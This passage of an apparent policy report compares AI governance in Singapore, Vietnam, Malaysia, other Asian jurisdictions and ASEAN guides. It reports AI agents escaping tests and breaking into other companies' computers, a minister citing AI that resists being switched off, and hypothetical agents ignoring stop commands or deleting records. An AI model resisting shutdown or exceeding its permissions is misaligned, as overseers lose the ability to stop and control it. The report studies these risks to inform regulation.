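The digital ministry calls its approach practical and balanced, with guardrails and space for innovation. As in Japan, the speed of revision supports this description. IMDA published version 1.5 four months after the first version, with feedback from more than 60 companies, and the additions on override rates and software-enforced limits are real improvements.

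How companies use the advice is much less clear. IMDA's 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, and its own on OpenClaw, show that the measures are feasible, but not how common they are, because organisations volunteered their own examples. Some of the work also began before the framework existed, including GovTech's rollout, which started three months earlier. The feedback and case studies don't show what share of the companies using agents in Singapore have set checkpoints, let alone audited their reviewers.

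Even the published examples do not always follow IMDA's advice. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the data it needs, but Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. The company applies stricter controls to the agent that communicates with outsiders, and employees check incoming messages before they reach it. This may be a reasonable trade-off, but because the framework is voluntary, the company alone decides whether it is.

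Voluntary guidance probably works well enough for a bank that MAS already regulates, or for a software company whose customers ask hard questions before they buy. It gives little protection against a firm that cuts corners, at least until something goes wrong and existing law applies, and none against people who mean harm. *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (CNA, 2026) reports a related point from Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, who said on 2 October 2026 that malicious users can get around AI companies' content filters, identity checks and pre-release tests by turning to openly available models.

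### Ministers' statements in autumn 2026

Two weeks earlier, on 17 September, Teo had written in a post that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, as Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). The post came amid calls by the heads of several leading AI companies to slow the development of models, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Civil aviation has mandatory safeguards, under which authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers, airlines report serious incidents, and independent investigators study accidents.

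Her next statements were more cautious. On 2 October she described several layers of defence, including stronger cybersecurity, human oversight and clear limits on AI, according to Chee's *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (2026). Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was studying such safeguards as systems become more autonomous. Government agencies had so far reported no cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent. On 7 October Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in the same ministry, said the government was running trials of agents and strengthening its frameworks to account for their autonomy, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

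A study of safeguards can lead to a law or to another edition of the voluntary framework. If ministers choose a law for high-risk uses, they could turn parts of version 1.5 into duties fairly easily. An inspector could ask a company for its register of agents, its list of actions that need approval and its reviewers' override rates. The advice to keep approval requests "digestible" would be much harder to enforce.

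## Vietnam: Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI law

Vietnam already has binding safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, while Singapore's ministers are still studying them. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law 134/2025/QH15) on 10 December 2025, with nearly 91% of 434 lawmakers in favour, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced AI provisions in another law that had been in force for two months. Its safeguards draw on EU and South Korean models, and its measures to promote AI resemble Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

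Two later documents provide the detail needed to apply the law. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out procedures, and Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists 46 high-risk systems.

The law excludes AI used solely for defence, security or encryption. VietnamPlus' *Resolution No.57* explains that it regulates uses of AI rather than models because models change too quickly. *Vietnam*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the broader 2025 draft would have required evaluations and stronger cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risks. Lawmakers left those duties out, so Vietnam has no counterpart to South Korea's compute threshold.

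### Three risk levels and no banned tier

Article 9 of Vietnam's AI law divides systems into high, medium and low risk, and Article 7 separately lists prohibited acts. Vietnam Briefing, a business publication, instead describes four risk levels, the highest being "unacceptable" systems that the law bans. The fourth level may come from the 2025 draft, which had four, as Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* reported.

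Article 7 mostly restricts what people do with AI. For example, people may use a voice-cloning program to dub films, but not to deceive others systematically and cause them serious harm. The article also prohibits acts that don't correspond to any type of AI system, such as erasing mandatory labels.

Vietnam Briefing says the law bans large-scale facial recognition without consent. Article 7 doesn't mention facial recognition, although it does prohibit using data in breach of privacy law. Decision 33 classes one form of large-scale biometric identification, used in public-interest civil cases, as high-risk rather than banned.

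### From classification to withdrawal

The provider classifies its system before anyone uses it and is legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification. A system is high-risk if it is on the prime minister's list, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a newspaper's legal advice column. A system not on the list is medium-risk if it could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk. A provider that cannot determine the level can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance. The decree keeps many internal tools, office programs and games out of the high- and medium-risk levels, according to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

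For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider then prepares a file on the system's purpose, affected users, main input data and safeguards. It notifies the ministry by filing a declaration, rather than a licence application, through a national online portal that automatically issues an identification code.

A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment before use. The assessor checks it against Article 14, which covers risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, transparency and incident handling. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an English translation, shows two routes. For 40 of the 46 systems, the provider may assess itself or hire an accredited body. The other six need certification by an outside body:

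- four systems for ethnic and religious affairs, including one that stops benefit payments on suspicion of fraud
- a robot that treats patients without a health professional confirming each change of settings
- large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases

The division is surprising in places. For example, a provider can assess its own system for steering an aircraft away from a collision. The Decision gives no reason for this, but perhaps it is because aviation authorities already certify aircraft equipment.

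The provider must keep technical files and logs throughout. The law does not set a number of years, whereas South Korea requires five. A provider does not have to reveal source code to meet its general duty to account for the system, but inspectors can demand logs and training data. Article 31 also lists source code among the material officials must keep confidential, which suggests that they may sometimes receive it.

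Once the system is running, the provider must maintain a way for people to monitor it and intervene. The deployer must have its own arrangements for human monitoring and intervention, and the provider must tell the deployer about safe operating conditions and known risks, according to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*.

Incident reporting applies to systems at every risk level. A serious incident is one that causes or threatens significant harm, for example to life, property, cybersecurity or public order. Providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours in urgent cases and within five working days otherwise, followed by a fuller report within 15 days. The government relaxed these deadlines from earlier drafts, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines*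 (2026).

After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system. Article 12 doesn't specify when a repair is enough and when the system has to go offline, but the authorities can order a suspension, recall or new assessment. They can also suspend a system if an inspection shows that its provider classified it dishonestly.

### Duties by role, and who pays for harm

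| Role | Before use | During use | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No separate duty to classify or notify | Keep the system safe; find and fix faults | Fix, suspend or recall it; notify the authorities |
| Provider | Classify; notify if medium- or high-risk; arrange an assessment if high-risk | Manage risks, keep records and maintain human oversight if high-risk | Fix, suspend or recall it; notify the authorities |
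| Deployer | Adopt the provider's classification | Label misleading AI content; if high-risk, keep to the stated purpose, monitor and be able to intervene | Record and report it; help to fix it |
| User | None | If high-risk, follow instructions and make no unauthorised changes | Record and report it; help to fix it |

If a deployer changes a system's function in a way that raises its risk, the deployer must work with the provider to reclassify it. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, lawmakers placed most duties on providers and deployers and gave developers more latitude so as not to discourage research.

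If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim first and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. An injured patient therefore doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. But a small clinic that deployed the system might run out of money before its supplier reimburses it, and the law only encourages insurance, without requiring it.

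### Human control and the "human-in-command" reading

Article 4 makes it a principle to maintain human oversight and "the capacity of human intervention over all decisions and actions" (VGP's translation) of AI systems at all three risk levels. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee and intervene in, and deployers to preserve the ability to intervene during use. Article 7 prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying these controls, so a manager who disables an override because it slows down work could break the law before any harm occurs.

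None of these articles requires a person to approve every decision. A human over the loop, who supervises and can step in, is enough.

VietnamPlus, the state news agency's website, describes the law's approach as "human-in-command", a phrase that does not appear in the translated law. It cites the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, for the principle that AI is a support tool and that people must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters. The minister's reading clarifies who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't add a duty to approve each one.

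The list of high-risk systems supports this interpretation. The ministry used five criteria to compile it, including the extent of human control, and most of the 46 entries apply only if the system acts without a person's approval. If the law required approval each time, these systems would be illegal rather than high-risk.

The rules for public bodies are harder to reconcile. Article 27 bars AI from replacing an official's authority and makes the official responsible for reviewing its results. An agency that runs a high-risk system must also publish an impact assessment covering human oversight, excluding confidential material. Yet the list of high-risk systems includes one that makes final decisions on registrations in ethnic and religious affairs without review by an official. Listing such a system does not make it lawful, because Decision 33 repeats that AI may not take over officials'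 powers. The government still needs to explain when, if ever, an agency could use one.

### A bank's lending system, from classification to use

Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that scores loan applicants, approves or rejects them, and pays out the money. The company sells it under its own brand, so it is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. The system is on the list if it meets three conditions:

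1. It makes the final decision to approve or reject credit.
2. The bank acts on that decision without independent approval by a credit officer.
3. The loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

If the threshold were 500 million dong (an invented figure), the system would be high-risk when it approved a loan of 600 million dong on its own. The company would prepare its file, notify the ministry and receive a code. It could then carry out the conformity assessment itself, for instance by checking its data for bias and testing whether bank staff can stop a payment.

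The bank assigns people to watch the system's approvals and gives them the power to halt lending. One night, a faulty update causes the system to approve hundreds of people who can't repay. Staff stop the system and tell the company, which restores the previous version. If the incident is serious and urgent, the bank and the company each have 72 hours to send a preliminary report. The company must also reassess the system if the repair materially changes it.

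The bank could avoid the high-risk duties by having a credit officer approve each loan. South Korea has a similar exception for systems where a person takes part in the final decision, and both exceptions carry a risk of automation bias. The Vietnamese wording is better because it requires independent approval. An inspector could fairly argue that an officer who accepts every recommendation in six seconds isn't approving loans independently.

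The threshold creates a bigger gap, because an app that automatically rejects applications for small loans is not high-risk under this entry, even if it turns away many poor families.

### Deadlines for existing systems

Systems already in use have time to adapt, and Decision 33 sets the dates for those on the list.

| Start of operation | Field | Deadline for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 August 2026 | Health care, education, finance | Before 1 September 2027 |
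| Before 15 August 2026 | Other listed fields | Before 1 March 2027 |
| In the six months from 15 August 2026 | Any listed field | Before 1 March 2027 |

The law itself sets grace periods, ending on the same two dates, for systems that were running before it took effect on 1 March 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). These systems can stay in use until then unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm.

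Oddly, under these dates, a bank that launched its lending system in July 2026 has until September 2027 to comply, while a competitor that launched one in September 2026 has six months less.

### Foreign providers

The law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Dang and Thai's *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law* interprets this as covering the supply of a system that a foreign company has built entirely abroad.

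A foreign provider of any high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. That stricter rule currently covers only six types of system, most of them for public authorities. South Korea bases its representative requirement on a foreign company's revenue and number of users, so a small foreign start-up could need a representative in Vietnam but not in South Korea.

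Tilleke & Gibbins point out that the decree does not explain how the rule applies to cross-border services. For example, a hospital that sends data to a model abroad may not know whether the model's provider needs an office in Hanoi. The government did drop the draft decree's general requirement for local operations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

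### What Vietnam borrowed from the EU and what it changed

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) finds that much of the Vietnamese law comes from the EU's AI Act. The risk levels, the conformity assessment and the separate duties of providers and deployers all have European counterparts. Baker McKenzie cautions that there are also "many discrepancies", so a company can't assume that complying with the EU act will be enough in Vietnam.

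The high-risk lists differ most. Morrison Foerster counts 31 systems in transport on Vietnam's list, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in litigation. Many of the transport entries concern aviation, including the allocation of boarding gates. The list omits recruitment, which the EU treats as high-risk and South Korea includes among its high-impact fields. A company in Hanoi that lets AI reject job applicants therefore has no high-risk duties under the present list.

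In Vietnam, the prime minister can change the list by decision. Apolitical considers this an advantage because the rules can keep up with technology without a new law. A company's duties can therefore also change without a vote in parliament.

The law devotes a chapter to digital sovereignty. It directs the state to build computing infrastructure and support language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and Article 18 prioritizes mastering core technologies to reduce dependence on other countries. These provisions, together with the requirement to run certain essential applications on national infrastructure, make control over supply a much larger part of the Vietnamese law than of the European one.

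Vietnam's law also gives the state wide discretion. Article 7 prohibits false content that could seriously harm national security or public order, but the law does not define either term. Someone who fakes news of a bank's collapse to start a panic would presumably break this rule, but officials could also try to use it against satire.

### Criticisms and the ministry's reply

Nong, in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomes the law but objects that it has no specific criteria for assigning systems to risk levels. Decision 33 has since answered much of this objection, because its entries set fairly detailed conditions. Some remain vague, such as deployment "on a large scale" in education, and others depend on amounts that the State Bank has to set.

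Nong also finds the liability rules too general for highly autonomous systems, since a victim may be unable to prove fault when nobody can explain the system's decision. Requiring the deployer to pay first helps, but only for high-risk systems that were run according to the rules.

The lack of individual rights is a more serious problem. The law gives people no express right to have an AI decision explained, to object to it, or to have someone review it. A bank must be able to intervene in its lending system, but a rejected applicant can't make the bank do so. South Korea's guideline at least recommends that people be able to object.

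Nong also doubts that regulators have the staff, expertise and money to supervise complex systems. Self-assessment followed by inspection reduces their workload. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* presents this approach as a balance between control and innovation. But inspectors may discover a poor assessment only after the system has hurt someone.

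Penalties are also uncertain. Lawmakers removed revenue-based fines from the bill before passing it. The law provides for administrative sanctions and criminal prosecution but states no amounts, and the government must set out the administrative sanctions.

When journalists asked the science ministry on 30 September 2026 about calls from AI companies to slow development, the ministry maintained that Vietnam's rules were sufficient. Its research institute said that "legal liability does not shift to the machine" as systems become more autonomous, according to Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026). The institute also argued that an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's computers did not prove that AI in general was out of human control.

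That is true of a single incident, but by then three other developers had acknowledged similar ones. Liability also doesn't ensure that an agent can be stopped, since a court can hold a company responsible for one that nobody managed to stop. The law places no separate safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models.

### The first months in force

The government issued the decree two months after the law took effect, and the list two months after that. For its first five and a half months, the law imposed duties on high-risk systems, but no list was in force to show which systems those were. On 5 June 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the notification portal had not opened, that the government had announced no formal alternative, and that guidance on how to carry out conformity assessments was still pending.

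Companies can try out new systems in a regulatory sandbox with lighter rules. Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet the conditions have legal protection during testing, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). Good results can count towards a conformity assessment or reduce a company's duties, and the authorities can stop a trial that becomes dangerous. A bank unsure whether its staff could halt a lending system in time could use such a trial to find out before the 2027 deadlines.

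## Malaysia's planned law and five other jurisdictions

Malaysia, unlike Vietnam, has no AI law yet. In September 2024 the science ministry published its voluntary National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which encourage developers and deployers to adopt principles such as fairness and transparency. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the government now wants enforceable duties that cover a system's whole life. On 10 July 2026 the National AI Office (NAIO) published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to respond.

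Progress on the bill has been uneven. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the drafting was almost finished (The Star, *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*, 2025). Three months later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the bill was at an early stage (Malay Mail, 2026). MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP)* shows that in March the government was still inviting organisations to bid to develop it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described the July consultation as "pre-drafting" (BSA, 2026). In September the digital minister said the bill would reach parliament by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026).

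The proposals come from the consultation paper, which companies can read and criticise, and from ministers' statements, some of which go further than the paper.

| Element | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| National Guidelines | Published in 2024; voluntary |
| Scope, principles, risk tiers, incident reports, central authority, sandbox | Proposed in the July consultation paper |
| Stricter testing of high-risk systems, safety rules for children's chatbots, crisis protocols | Announced by the minister or ministry in October and November |
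| The bill itself | Not yet before parliament; expected by early 2027 |
| Malaysia AI Safety Institute | Launched in July; still under development |

### Who would have duties

NAIO proposes to regulate developers and deployers. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including a company that trains, adapts or later modifies a model or builds it into a larger system. A deployer decides whether, where and how people use the system. For example, a hospital that retrains a diagnostic tool on its patients' scans would be both a developer and a deployer.

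An organisation's responsibility would increase with its control over the system at a given stage. NAIO counts the power to suspend or withdraw a system among the things a deployer may control, which helps controllability by connecting responsibility to whoever can switch the system off. But the planned law has no separate category for providers, so a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand, without changing or running it, does not fit neatly as either a developer or a deployer. BSA objects that the developer category is too wide, since a firm that adds a ready-made model to its software knows much less about the model than the firm that trained it.

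The bill would cover AI systems placed on the market, designed, developed or used in Malaysia. It would also cover a system hosted abroad if its deployer is established in Malaysia. It would exempt personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security.

In June 2026 the minister said the government wants to cover the whole life cycle of an AI system because one that was safe at first can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it on a different group of people (Astro Awani, *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI*, 2026). For instance, an agent that books appointments is fairly harmless until a clinic connects it to the system that orders medicines.

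### Human review and the three tiers

Malaysia's AI Governance Bill would require developers and deployers to have "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. This means applying them actively, in proportion to the system's nature and likely impact. Under the human dignity principle, AI must not remove "meaningful human agency" or place important decisions entirely beyond human review, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026).

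This wording leaves open when the review takes place. Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to decide who receives aid. An official could check each refusal before it goes out, or the agency could send refusals automatically and review only those that people appeal. Both allow human review, but under the second a family may go weeks without money while it waits for the review.

NAIO sorts systems into three tiers:

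- **Unacceptable risk:** someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm. The bill would ban it.
- **High risk:** nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. The duties include risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and measures to reduce the risk.
- **Low risk:** the system presents no foreseeable material harm. The principles still apply, with lighter compliance.

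The proposed definition of harm covers death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty and the breach of any written law, but is not exhaustive, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. Assessors would consider how likely, severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how many people it affects. The consultation paper gives clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk areas, according to Access Partnership's *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026). Vietnam's high-risk list leaves out recruitment, so a hiring system could face stricter rules in Malaysia.

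The top tier is unusual because it depends on a person's intention rather than on a type of use. The EU, by contrast, bans social scoring regardless of the operator's intention. BSA argues that criminal law already covers people who intend harm, whatever tool they use, and that a ban should list specific practices. This objection is strong because someone who clones voices to commit fraud is already breaking the law, and an honest company would learn little from the tier about which products to avoid.

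### Systems that avoid being switched off

On 28 October 2026 Gobind gave parliament another reason for the bill. He said the government was aware that autonomous AI might act against human instructions and avoid being switched off, "as reported by Anthropic" (translated from Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026)). Few ministers in the region have linked a planned law so directly to loss of control. Gobind also named impersonation and false information as particular concerns.

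The July proposals address this risk only indirectly. None of the summaries mentions a duty to test whether a model resists shutdown, or a separate track, like South Korea's, for the most capable models. A system that ignores a stop command would probably fall into the high-risk tier if it endangered patients or a power grid, and its deployer would then have to provide human oversight. It is less clear whether that tier would cover an agent that broke out of a test and entered another company's computers, as several did in 2026, because nobody dies or loses their liberty in such a case. The closest category is the breach of a written law, but BSA wants NAIO to delete or narrow it because a violation of office procurement rules could be treated as seriously as one that causes injury. NAIO could meet that criticism by listing the laws that count, including those on computer crime.

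A second dispute concerns general-purpose models. NAIO would let the authority set requirements for a whole class of AI systems, defined by what they can do, with the developer as the main duty-holder. BSA prefers to regulate only specified high-risk uses, because a general model may be used only for low-risk tasks such as sorting files. Regulating uses makes sense for harms such as unfair lending, which arise from a particular use, but resistance to shutdown can come from the model itself and appear in many products. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model can't retrain it, so rules on use alone would make it responsible for a fault that the developer is better able to fix.

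In early October the minister said that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Human oversight was already in the consultation paper. If the drafters make testing mandatory, they will need to decide who does it and whether it includes trying to stop the system while it is running.

### Incident reports and enforcement

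Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including failures, misuse, unexpected effects and near misses. An agent that tries to delete a hospital's records but is blocked because it lacks permission would count as a near miss. Reports would describe the incident, its cause if known, any foreseeable harm, the steps taken to contain the incident and the repairs. The public could also complain through a separate channel.

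Near misses are important for controllability because a failed attempt to get around a control can show engineers where it is weak before anyone is harmed. But the duty to report them could produce too many reports. NAIO has set no threshold or deadline, and the duty appears to cover all risk tiers, so a film recommendation that surprises a viewer might technically be an "unexpected effect". BSA wants reports to be mandatory only for high-risk uses, and a single report to suffice where several laws require one. A better compromise might be to require near-miss reports only when a system exceeded its permissions or resisted an instruction. Vietnam also requires incident reports at every risk level, but only for serious incidents, and it sets deadlines.

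A new Central AI Authority would investigate incidents, publish findings and issue directions to reduce risks. It could appoint existing regulators to apply the rules in their own sectors. BSA says the authority could also compel companies to produce records, and wants safeguards for source code and model weights. Neither Baker McKenzie nor Rahmat Lim & Partners mentions any fines in the proposals, so the penalty, if any, for ignoring a direction remains unknown. The proposals also include a regulatory sandbox.

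### Chatbots for children

The digital ministry has promised rules for chatbots and apps aimed at children. Developers would have to build in safety features from the start, assess risks regularly and filter harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In June the minister had said the government did not plan to regulate AI output directly. A filtering requirement is arguably a rule about design rather than output, but someone still has to define what the filter should block.

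On 24 November Gobind told parliament that the government was developing crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms for high-risk areas, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). One concern is that children may become emotionally dependent on AI companions. The government will choose the mechanisms after studying risk patterns in each sector, with help from the health and family ministries. China's draft rules for human-like chatbots were already more specific about when a person must step in.

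### The Malaysia AI Safety Institute

In July 2026 the prime minister launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent government corporation that takes over the National AI Office's work. The launch also introduced the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which is to help regulators and organisations evaluate and reduce risks, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. The institute's short name is MY-AISafe, according to AI Malaysia's *About NAIO*, and in October the minister listed it under that name among the technical initiatives supporting the bill.

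In November the minister still described the institute as under development. Its planned work is research, testing, risk assessment, evaluation methods and safety standards. The proposed Central AI Authority would also support testing, so the government will have to decide how to divide that work between them. The institute could test models and leave the authority to order repairs, since the institute has no announced power to compel companies to act.

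An AI code of ethics and a platform called MY-AI Standards accompany it. CyberSecurity Malaysia built the platform with NAIO so that organisations can learn about applying AI standards, according to Newswav's *M’sia launches MY-AI standards to combat deepfakes and build trust*. The government also plans a sovereign AI cloud under its 2027 budget to protect strategic national information. The cloud concerns control over data and supply, and would not by itself make a model easier to stop.

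### Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines, Taiwan and Hong Kong

**Indonesia** has ethical guidance on AI and a binding data protection law. In Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023, the communications minister asks companies that program AI, and public and private operators of electronic systems, not to let AI set policy or make decisions on matters that concern humanity. The circular has no penalties of its own. Under the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, people can object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences or affects them significantly. The organisation that controls the data is responsible, and administrative fines under the law can reach 2% of annual revenue. In 2025 the ministry was preparing two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on ethics.

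**Thailand**'s Electronic Transactions Development Agency publishes voluntary guidelines on AI governance, and in mid-2025 it consulted on principles for a law. The principles would keep AI under human control and its actions attributable to people. Regulators in each sector would decide which uses to prohibit or treat as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems would manage the risks, and deployers would arrange human oversight and keep logs. Authorities could order a non-compliant service to stop. These proposals had no legal force in 2025, but the Personal Data Protection Act already applied to AI systems that use personal data, with administrative fines of up to five million baht.

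**The Philippines** applies its Data Privacy Act of 2012 to AI. The National Privacy Commission's Advisory No. 2024-04, issued in December 2024, calls for meaningful human intervention and holds the organisation that controls the personal data accountable for the AI system's results. The advisory interprets the Act and creates no new offences. Breaching the law can lead to an administrative fine of up to five million pesos for a single act, and some violations carry prison terms. Members of Congress filed several AI bills in 2025, including a Senate bill for comprehensive regulation.

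**Taiwan**'s legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Its seven principles include accountability and human autonomy, which includes allowing human oversight. The National Science and Technology Council is the central authority, and the digital ministry develops a framework for classifying risks. High-risk products need clear warnings, and the government is to decide who is liable for them and how victims get compensation. The Act itself contains no fines. It gives the government two years to bring other laws into line, so any penalties will come from those laws.

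**Hong Kong** relies on guidance and existing law. The privacy commissioner's Model Personal Data Protection Framework of June 2024 is for organisations that buy and use AI involving personal data. It recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, and accepts less human involvement where the risk is low. It also recommends that senior managers take part in overseeing AI. Ignoring the framework is not an offence, but the commissioner can issue an enforcement notice to an organisation that breaches the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. Disobeying the notice can bring a fine of HK$50,000 and two years in prison on a first conviction.

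### A law, a bill, or guidance

Taiwan has an AI statute in force, but it assigns most tasks to the government. Malaysia's bill would place more direct duties on companies if parliament passes it roughly as NAIO proposed, and Thailand's 2025 principles took a similar approach. The Indonesian circular, the Philippine advisory and the Hong Kong framework depend on data protection law for their penalties. That works fairly well for a system that rejects job applicants, because such a system must use their personal data. It provides little protection against an agent that shuts down a factory's pumps and ignores the operator's command to stop, since the agent may never process personal data.

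## ASEAN's voluntary guides

Six of the jurisdictions described so far belong to ASEAN: Singapore, Vietnam, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. ASEAN has no legislature, so it publishes voluntary guidance for its eleven members and the companies operating there. The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published in February 2024, is mainly for companies. A January 2025 expansion covers generative AI and is for regional policymakers. The Responsible AI Roadmap helps governments decide what to do first.

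### Singapore's part in the drafting

Singapore led the work on the 2024 Guide and consulted the other members, partner governments and companies, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. Digital ministers launched the Guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The next month, ASEAN set up a working group on AI governance, chaired by IMDA. The group prepared the expansion, which appeared on 17 January 2025.

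The Guide's text also shows Singapore's influence. It cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, and ASEAN adapted its risk questionnaire from the framework's companion self-assessment guide. For practical help, the Guide refers readers to Singapore's AI Verify tools, advice on redesigning jobs and collection of case studies. Three of the six organisations in the Guide's own case studies are Singaporean (a health technology start-up and two government bodies). The Guide also draws on documents from the EU, the OECD and UNESCO, but a company that already follows Singapore's framework would probably have little to change.

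### What the 2024 Guide asks

The Guide covers "traditional" AI, which predicts, classifies or recommends, in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications. It has seven principles.

| Principle | What ASEAN asks of companies |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI takes part in a decision, and explain the result in terms they understand |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct it |
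| Security and safety | Assess risks, guard against attacks and let people intervene |
| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit, without tricks that manipulate users |
| Privacy and data governance | Collect only the data needed and control who can see it |
| Accountability and integrity | Answer for the system's decisions; record and correct errors |
| Robustness and reliability | Make sure the system copes with unexpected inputs and gives consistent results |

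A four-part governance framework turns the principles into tasks. Under the part on internal structures, companies should assign responsibilities and refer riskier projects to more senior people. In Singapore's government, for example, teams building products on language models can experiment freely, but they need approval from a central group before outsiders test the product and again before full launch. ASEAN accepts that a small firm may not have enough staff for an ethics board.

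Another part helps the company decide how closely people should watch the system. The part on operations covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the finished system, including tests with deliberately difficult inputs. The questionnaire suggests backup procedures and a way to shut down safety-critical systems gracefully.

The guide's last part covers customers, employees and other people affected. If a fully automated decision could affect someone significantly, ASEAN considers it reasonable to let a person review it. Vietnam's binding AI law gives people no express right to such a review, so the voluntary guide goes further on this point, at least on paper.

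ASEAN separately advises governments to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote governance tools and educate the public. None of the five recommendations is to pass an AI law or appoint a regulator. At the regional level, ASEAN proposed a working group, guidance on generative AI and a collection of case studies.

### Severity, probability and the human role

To choose a level of human involvement, a company rates both the severity and the probability of harm from its system as low or high, which gives a four-cell matrix. It also considers how many people the system could affect, whether the harm is reversible, and whether human involvement is practical. ASEAN leaves the definition of harm to each sector.

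Three systems show how this works.

| System | Severity | Probability | Likely human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommender in an online shop | Low: an unwanted purchase | Low | Out of the loop, though the shop still tells customers that it uses AI |
| Loan screener | Fairly high: people's livelihoods, though a bank can reverse a refusal | Depends on errors and bias | Over the loop with review on request, or in the loop |
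| Medical triage tool | Very high: a patient could die waiting | Low for each patient | In the loop: a nurse or doctor decides who goes first |

The recommender is easy to classify, but its classification can change depending on what it recommends. ASEAN points out that if many people use the same tool to pick stocks, they may buy and sell at the same time and make the market less stable.

The loan screener is harder to classify because the wording is flawed. ASEAN rates a system high-risk if the severity "and/or" the probability of harm is high. Taken literally, that covers three of the four combinations of severity and probability. The fourth is minimal risk, which leaves none for medium risk. Later in the guide, ASEAN gives a more workable general rule, recommending a human in the loop where both are high. Systems with only one high rating can then count as medium-risk. ASEAN accepts either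 full or supervisory human control for these, so two banks could reasonably choose different controls for the same software.

Deciding how much human oversight the triage tool needs also takes judgement. If it badly misjudges one patient in 500, the risk to each patient is low, but a hospital that sees 200 patients a day would have such an error every two or three days. ASEAN advises companies to use a lower threshold for calling harm severe in health care than in online shopping, which supports having a nurse or doctor decide.

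Practicality is a riskier factor to consider. ASEAN correctly observes that nobody can approve each order in high-speed trading, but a company could use the same argument to excuse weak oversight of any fast system. The speed might instead be a reason not to automate the task at all.

### Where the matrix fails for agents

The matrix works best for a system that makes one kind of decision. An AI agent may take thousands of small, varied actions, and the result depends on whether the company rates each action or the agent's work as a whole.

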